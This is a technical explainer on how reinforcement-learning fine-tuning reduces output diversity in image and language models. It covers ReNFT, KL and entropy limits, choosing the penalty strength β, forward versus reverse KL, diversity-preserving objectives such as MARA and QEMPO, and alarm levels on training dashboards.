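ReNFT scored about 1% lower than DiffusionNFT on each reward, and its DreamSim distance was 59% and 55% higher. The 1% understates the loss, because the base model already reaches 92% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore. Relative to the changes made by DiffusionNFT's training, ReNFT gave up 14% of the PickScore gain and recovered 57% of the lost distance. On GenEval, it gave up 3% of the gain and recovered 43% of the lost distance.

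DiverseGRPO reached higher reward and more variety than Flow-GRPO on both tasks with the same sampling settings, so Flow-GRPO clearly ended inside the frontier. But all the methods had a fixed training budget, and Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.80 is well below the 0.95 it reaches in Tan and colleagues' comparison, so longer training might change its distance from the frontier.

No other entry in the table matches the reward of DiffusionNFT's endpoint, so it could lie on the frontier, where the last gain in reward comes with a large loss of variety. A developer who can accept a slightly lower reward would keep much more variety by choosing another entry. An earlier checkpoint from the same run, or LoRA scaling, might make a similar trade more easily, but the table includes neither.

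The sampling settings also affect comparisons between the groups. The base model, Flow-GRPO and DiverseGRPO used guidance, which usually makes images less varied, while the other three did not. This difference does not affect the comparison between DiffusionNFT and ReNFT, since neither used guidance.

Bao and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that training suppresses kinds of image without deleting them. However, the base model performed a third of the steps for one image in every pair, so the tuned model may have relearned some of the variety from the base model instead of retaining it. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer who still has the base model.

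The repair also worked on two FLUX.2 models without new settings for the repair itself, although the tradeoff was less favourable. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 12% of its PickScore gain and recovered 35% of the lost DreamSim distance, while the 9-billion-parameter model lost 24% and recovered 44%. A developer could therefore expect the method to help on a new model, but could not predict from the earlier results how much of the reward gain would be lost.

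Even the repair can reduce variety if it runs too long. In the PickScore run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, variety peaked at around step 35 and then declined, as images in the model's usual style began to win more of the comparisons.

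## Using the curves to set a limit on optimisation

Training a model for longer usually increases reward and reduces variety, so the developer has to decide when to stop. A curve that holds for only one model and one training set-up could still help with that decision, because the developer can fit it to the beginning of the same run.

### A stopping point from a pilot run

Suppose a writing tool shows users eight drafts at a time. With invented numbers, the developer could set a limit in five steps.

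1. **Choose the diversity that the use requires.** The developer wants at least four effectively different drafts among the eight, which means a Vendi score of 4.
2. **Measure it on a pilot run.** On 100 prompts, the average score is 6.4 before training and 5.8, 5.3 and 4.8 after 50, 100 and 150 steps.
3. **Fit a curve.** The formula 6.4 × exp(−0.00192 × steps) matches all four points to within 0.02.
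4. **Predict the stopping point.** The curve reaches 4 at step 245. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.15. Aiming for 4.3 leaves a margin of two standard errors and moves the stopping point to about step 207.
5. **Check on held-out prompts.** The developer measures the checkpoint from step 200 on prompts that played no part in the fit, and goes back to an earlier checkpoint if the score is below 4.

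A straight line through the first and last points fits almost as well and reaches 4 at step 225, 20 steps earlier. The pilot can't show which curve is right, so the final check matters more than the choice of formula.

An average can also hide failures. If half the prompts score 6 and the other half score 2, the average is 4, but half the users see drafts that are nearly all alike. It would be better to require that, say, 90% of prompts score at least 3.

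A developer who saves frequent checkpoints can do without a curve by training past the limit and returning to the last acceptable checkpoint. But a curve can show early on whether the run is worth finishing. If the predicted reward at a Vendi score of 4 is too low for the product, more steps won't help and the developer should change the method. Cui and colleagues' forecast from the first 36 steps could serve this purpose, but it predicts accuracy from entropy, so the developer would still need to measure how entropy relates to the variety that users see.

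### What to limit

The limit itself can be on any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Main advantage | What a limit on it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model | Trainers often record it already | Variety that disappears at a small KL |
| Token entropy | It costs almost nothing to compute | Answers that differ in wording but use the same method |
| Measured diversity | It is closest to what the user needs | Losses that the metric ignores, and errors that it counts as variety |
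| Number of steps | The developer knows it in advance | Any change in learning rate, batch size, data or model |

Measured diversity is the best final criterion, because the other three matter only through their effect on it. It also takes the most compute, since each measurement requires several outputs per prompt. A reasonable compromise is to track KL and entropy at every step and measure diversity at every checkpoint.

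A KL limit also needs to specify whether it applies per token or per answer. A limit of 0.5 nats per token allows a KL divergence of 100 nats over a 200-token answer, while a limit of 0.5 nats per answer allows hardly any change.

### A KL limit that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues offer one theoretical rule for setting the KL limit when training on a learned reward. From their ceiling on the gain, they conclude that the limit should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A lower limit gives up possible reward, while a higher one may let the model start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

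The theory gives two versions of the limit. No policy can benefit from more than about log(1 + 2pM) nats, while the theory's construction is guaranteed to use about log(p√(2M)) nats well.

| Comparisons | p | Guaranteed to be useful (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 9.9 |

Ten times the data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats by the upper bound, and half that by the guaranteed version.

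Nobody knows p for a real task, and a tenfold error in p shifts the upper bound as much as a tenfold change in the amount of data. The constant factors are also unknown. A developer can therefore use the rule to adjust a limit that already works, but not to choose the first limit. If 6 nats worked best with 20,000 comparisons, a limit of up to 8.3 nats would be worth trying with 200,000.

The evidence for the rule is indirect because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak in gold reward, while a KL limit depends on where the peak lies. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

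The rule also doesn't protect diversity, because more preference data justifies a higher KL limit, and a higher limit permits a narrower model. If a tuned model keeps only a set of outputs with total probability q under the base model, and their relative probabilities don't change, its KL from the base model is log(1/q). A limit of 6 nats would therefore allow tuning to remove all but about 1/400 of the base model's probability, and a limit of 8.3 nats all but about 1/4,000.

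### A KL value that was safe at two sizes out of three

Gao and colleagues found that models of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL, which suggested that a developer could find the limit on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, report a case where this would have gone wrong. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO and a learned reward. They added an entropy bonus to the reward instead of a KL penalty.

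At a low learning rate, KL grew roughly linearly in the smallest and largest models without an immediate collapse. In the 2.8-billion model, similar KL values coincided with severe overoptimisation. This model failed to beat its starting point at any of six bonus strengths, even after the researchers halved the learning rate. A limit taken from the smallest model would not have prevented overoptimisation in the middle one, nor would an average of the limits for the models on either side of it.

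These were single runs on one task, so Çağatan and Akgün can't rule out chance as the cause of the odd result. The runs also had no KL penalty. With one, training stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. The researchers explain that a KL penalty grows as a model drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus increases whenever the model gives its outputs lower probabilities. KL limits may transfer better between runs that have a penalty, but these experiments don't test that.

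Entropy limits also have a weakness. The entropy bonus decayed in stable runs and rose in overoptimised ones, so an alarm for low entropy would not have gone off during the failures. KL between successive versions of the model may be a better warning sign. It kept increasing in the runs with an entropy bonus, including some that looked healthy early on.

### Choosing the penalty from the odds

A developer can also limit optimisation through the strength of the KL penalty, β. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates a pressure towards collapse that the penalty only opposes, so β needs careful tuning. A formula from GX-Chen and colleagues gives a starting value for β.

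The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability of base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z. Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z. If the first answer earns Δ more reward than the second, then

new odds = base odds × exp(Δ/β)

To keep the multiplier at or below a chosen factor F, β must be at least Δ / log F. The table gives this minimum.

| Reward gap between two good answers | F = 2 | F = 10 | F = 100 |
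|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. With that β, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. Nearly all of the ideal policy's answers then come from the top of the reward range, even if people would hardly notice the difference in quality. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the base model can give keeps a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

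The minimum β also depends on the base model's odds. If the base model already prefers the better answer by 3 to 1 and the developer wants final odds of at most 10 to 1, the multiplier can be at most 3.3. For a gap of 0.1, β must then be at least 0.083 instead of 0.043.

A β large enough to protect variety may be too large for the model to learn much. Suppose good answers earn between 0.9 and 1 and wrong ones earn 0. With β = 0.14, the odds between two good answers at most double, while the odds of the best answers against wrong ones rise about a thousandfold. A model that is right 10% of the time could then reach about 99%. If good answers earned anything from 0.5 to 1, β would have to be 0.72 to keep the same limit on the odds between good answers. The odds against wrong answers would then rise at most fourfold, and accuracy could not exceed 31%. Such a β therefore protects variety and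 still allows much learning only when good answers differ much less in reward from one another than from wrong ones.

When all correct answers earn the same reward, Δ is zero and β has no effect on the odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues add that an entropy bonus has the same problem when rewards are unequal, because it also turns small reward gaps into exponential differences in probability.

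*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly can lead to a biased policy. A 70:30 preference for apples over oranges, for example, might become 90:10. In the usual preference model, a 70:30 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(7/3), or 0.85. With that gap and equal starting odds, the odds formula gives 70:30 at β = 1, 90:10 at β = 0.39 and almost 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

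GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 1.0, and the other had a reward of 0.75 but was more likely under the base model. The formula predicted that the ideal policy would switch from favouring one answer to favouring the other at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

Training may stop long before it reaches the ideal policy, and then the number of steps matters as well as β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly under idealised learning. With the natural policy gradient and no penalty, each step adds the learning rate times Δ, so the odds after t steps are the base odds times exp(learning rate × t × Δ). Stopping at step t therefore has the same effect on the odds as a penalty of 1/(learning rate × t).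 A developer can check whether training follows this pattern. If the odds between two answers tripled in the first 100 steps, they should be nine times the base odds by step 200 and 81 times by step 400.

### Whether another divergence helps

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(tuned ‖ base). The forward KL, KL(base ‖ tuned), rises more when the tuned model stops giving answers that the base model gave. Suppose the base model splits its answers equally between A and B, and the tuned model gives B only once in 10,000 times. The reverse KL is then 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 3.9 nats. As B becomes rarer still, the forward KL keeps growing, while the reverse KL cannot exceed log 2.

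*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the method samples several answers to each problem from the base model and separates out the problems that the base model nearly always solves. It trains on the harder problems with no penalty. On the easy ones, it applies a forward KL penalty computed from the base model's stored answers, so the model continues to be trained on what it could already do. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

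In tests on maths and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL scored higher than GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the divergence. DPH-RL also splits the problems by difficulty and rehearses old answers, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found that rehearsing correct solutions preserved variety on some tasks without a new divergence.

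Theory suggests that the direction of KL matters when rewards differ, but not when they are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy under a forward KL penalty is β × base(y) / (Λ − reward(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers earn the same reward, they keep their base odds, as under reverse KL. If two equally likely answers earn 1.0 and 0.9, the odds are 20 to 1 at β = 0.01 and 200 to 1 at β = 0.001, compared with 22,000 to 1 and 10⁴³ to 1 under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore favours the better answer much less strongly, but at β = 0.001 that answer still gets over 99% of the probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the same policy as the optimum under reverse KL after a transformation that exaggerates high rewards.

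This seems to conflict with the DPH-RL results, since all correct answers in those tasks normally earn the same reward. A likely explanation is that training doesn't reach the ideal policy. Trainers usually estimate reverse KL from the tuned model's own samples, so an answer that no longer appears contributes nothing to the estimate. Stored answers from the base model still provide a signal.

Other groups disagree about which direction is better:

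- Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, which reinforcement learning implicitly minimises.
- The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL can move a model towards a new task while leaving its old abilities intact, and that forward KL causes more forgetting.
- *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better in maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.
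- *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better, but it measured KL from a modified copy of the current model instead of the base model.

These studies use different reference models and estimate KL in different ways, so a developer would have to test both directions on their own task.

### Putting diversity into the objective

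Changing the reward can avoid the problem more directly. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, adds a bonus to every answer whose reward is above a chosen threshold. It picks the good answer that the base model likes most as an anchor, and gives each good answer y a reward of

reward(anchor) + β × log[base(anchor) / base(y)]

In the ideal policy, this bonus exactly cancels the base model's uneven probabilities, so all good answers are equally likely. For example, if the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.79 and answer B 0.01, and both are correct, B's bonus at β = 0.01 is only 0.044. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in models that design molecules. The developer must still decide which answers count as good, because MARA treats all answers above the threshold as equally desirable.

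*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%. *MaD-RL* (2026) lets the developer specify the whole target distribution. In one version, an answer's reward is the logarithm of its target share minus the logarithm of its current share. If the target is half A and half B, and the model gives A 80% of the time, the reward is −0.47 for A and 0.92 for B. This method suits tasks where the target is known and a program can count the answers, but not open-ended writing.

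Pan and colleagues instead maximise entropy subject to a minimum average reward. Under the ideal policy for their method, QEMPO, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(λ × reward). The formula doesn't include the base model, so answers with equal reward are equally likely. They compared QEMPO with the standard KL-penalised objective on four models trained on preference data. The diversity score averages diversity in wording, meaning and syntax, and GPT-4o rated quality from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the score before training, after standard training and after QEMPO.

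| Model | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3, 40.4, 42.9 | 6.00, 6.30, 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3, 41.8, 43.8 | 5.32, 5.68, 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3, 37.0, 38.7 | 7.78, 7.90, 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5, 38.0, 39.2 | 7.67, 7.80, 7.84 |

On every model, QEMPO produced more varied outputs than standard training. Its lead in quality is clear on the two small models, but on the larger ones it is no bigger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

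In theory, the developer chooses a minimum reward, which determines λ. Pan and colleagues instead set λ by hand, so nothing guaranteed a particular level of quality. When they varied 1/λ from 0.001 to 0.01 on the smallest Qwen model, diversity ranged from 41.7 to 43.6, and quality was highest at 0.004. A developer would still need a sweep like this to find the right value.

Maximising entropy can also reduce reward during reinforcement learning. In the maths runs, entropy sometimes grew out of control because the model could lower its loss on wrong answers by making them more random, and reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues fixed this by encouraging entropy only when the answers were correct. The resulting models had about the same pass@1 as the standard model and solved more problems at large k.

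### Alarm levels on a training dashboard

Practitioners often rely on fixed alarm levels instead of fitted curves. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook subtitled *What Broke & Why*, recommends several for runs with checkable rewards:

- Intervene if token entropy stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps in a row.
- Treat a KL of more than about 0.5 from the base model as too far.
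- Watch for the standard deviation of rewards within a group falling to zero, which means that GRPO has nothing left to learn from.
- Keep β at 0.001 or more to prevent drift, and at 0.005 or more if the model has begun to earn reward with repetitive text.

Verma says such signals usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The levels come from experience with runs on one or a few GPUs, and the handbook calls them starting points, not universal values. The chapter that sets them does not report how often they would have stopped a healthy run.

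Results from other groups suggest false alarms could be common. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, entropy in the plain GRPO run ended far below the alarm level, yet the run was about as accurate as the one that kept entropy near its starting level. The alarm would have made more sense as a way to protect coverage, which was slightly lower in the plain run. A falling standard deviation of rewards is also ambiguous, because it reaches zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right.

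The entropy level can't apply to every model and task either. Verma's own runs had entropies of about 0.4 to 0.5 in one group and 2.6 to 3.8 in another, and a run in the second group could lose most of its entropy without reaching 0.10. The handbook therefore advises fitting a separate curve of reward against entropy for each group of similar runs, and never comparing entropy levels between groups.

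By the odds formula, the recommended values of β do little to preserve variety. At β = 0.005, a reward gap of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by almost 500 million in the ideal policy. To keep the multiplier below 2, good answers could differ in reward by at most 0.0035. These values may well prevent drift or repetitive text, which is the purpose Verma gives for them, but a developer who needs varied outputs would need a much larger β or a different objective.

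A developer can test an alarm level using only the logs of earlier runs. Suppose 5 of 20 earlier runs collapsed, and the entropy alarm would have gone off in 4 of those 5 and in 6 of the 15 healthy runs. Stopping at every alarm would have cut short more healthy runs than collapsing ones, so the developer would do better to measure diversity at each alarm before deciding whether to stop.
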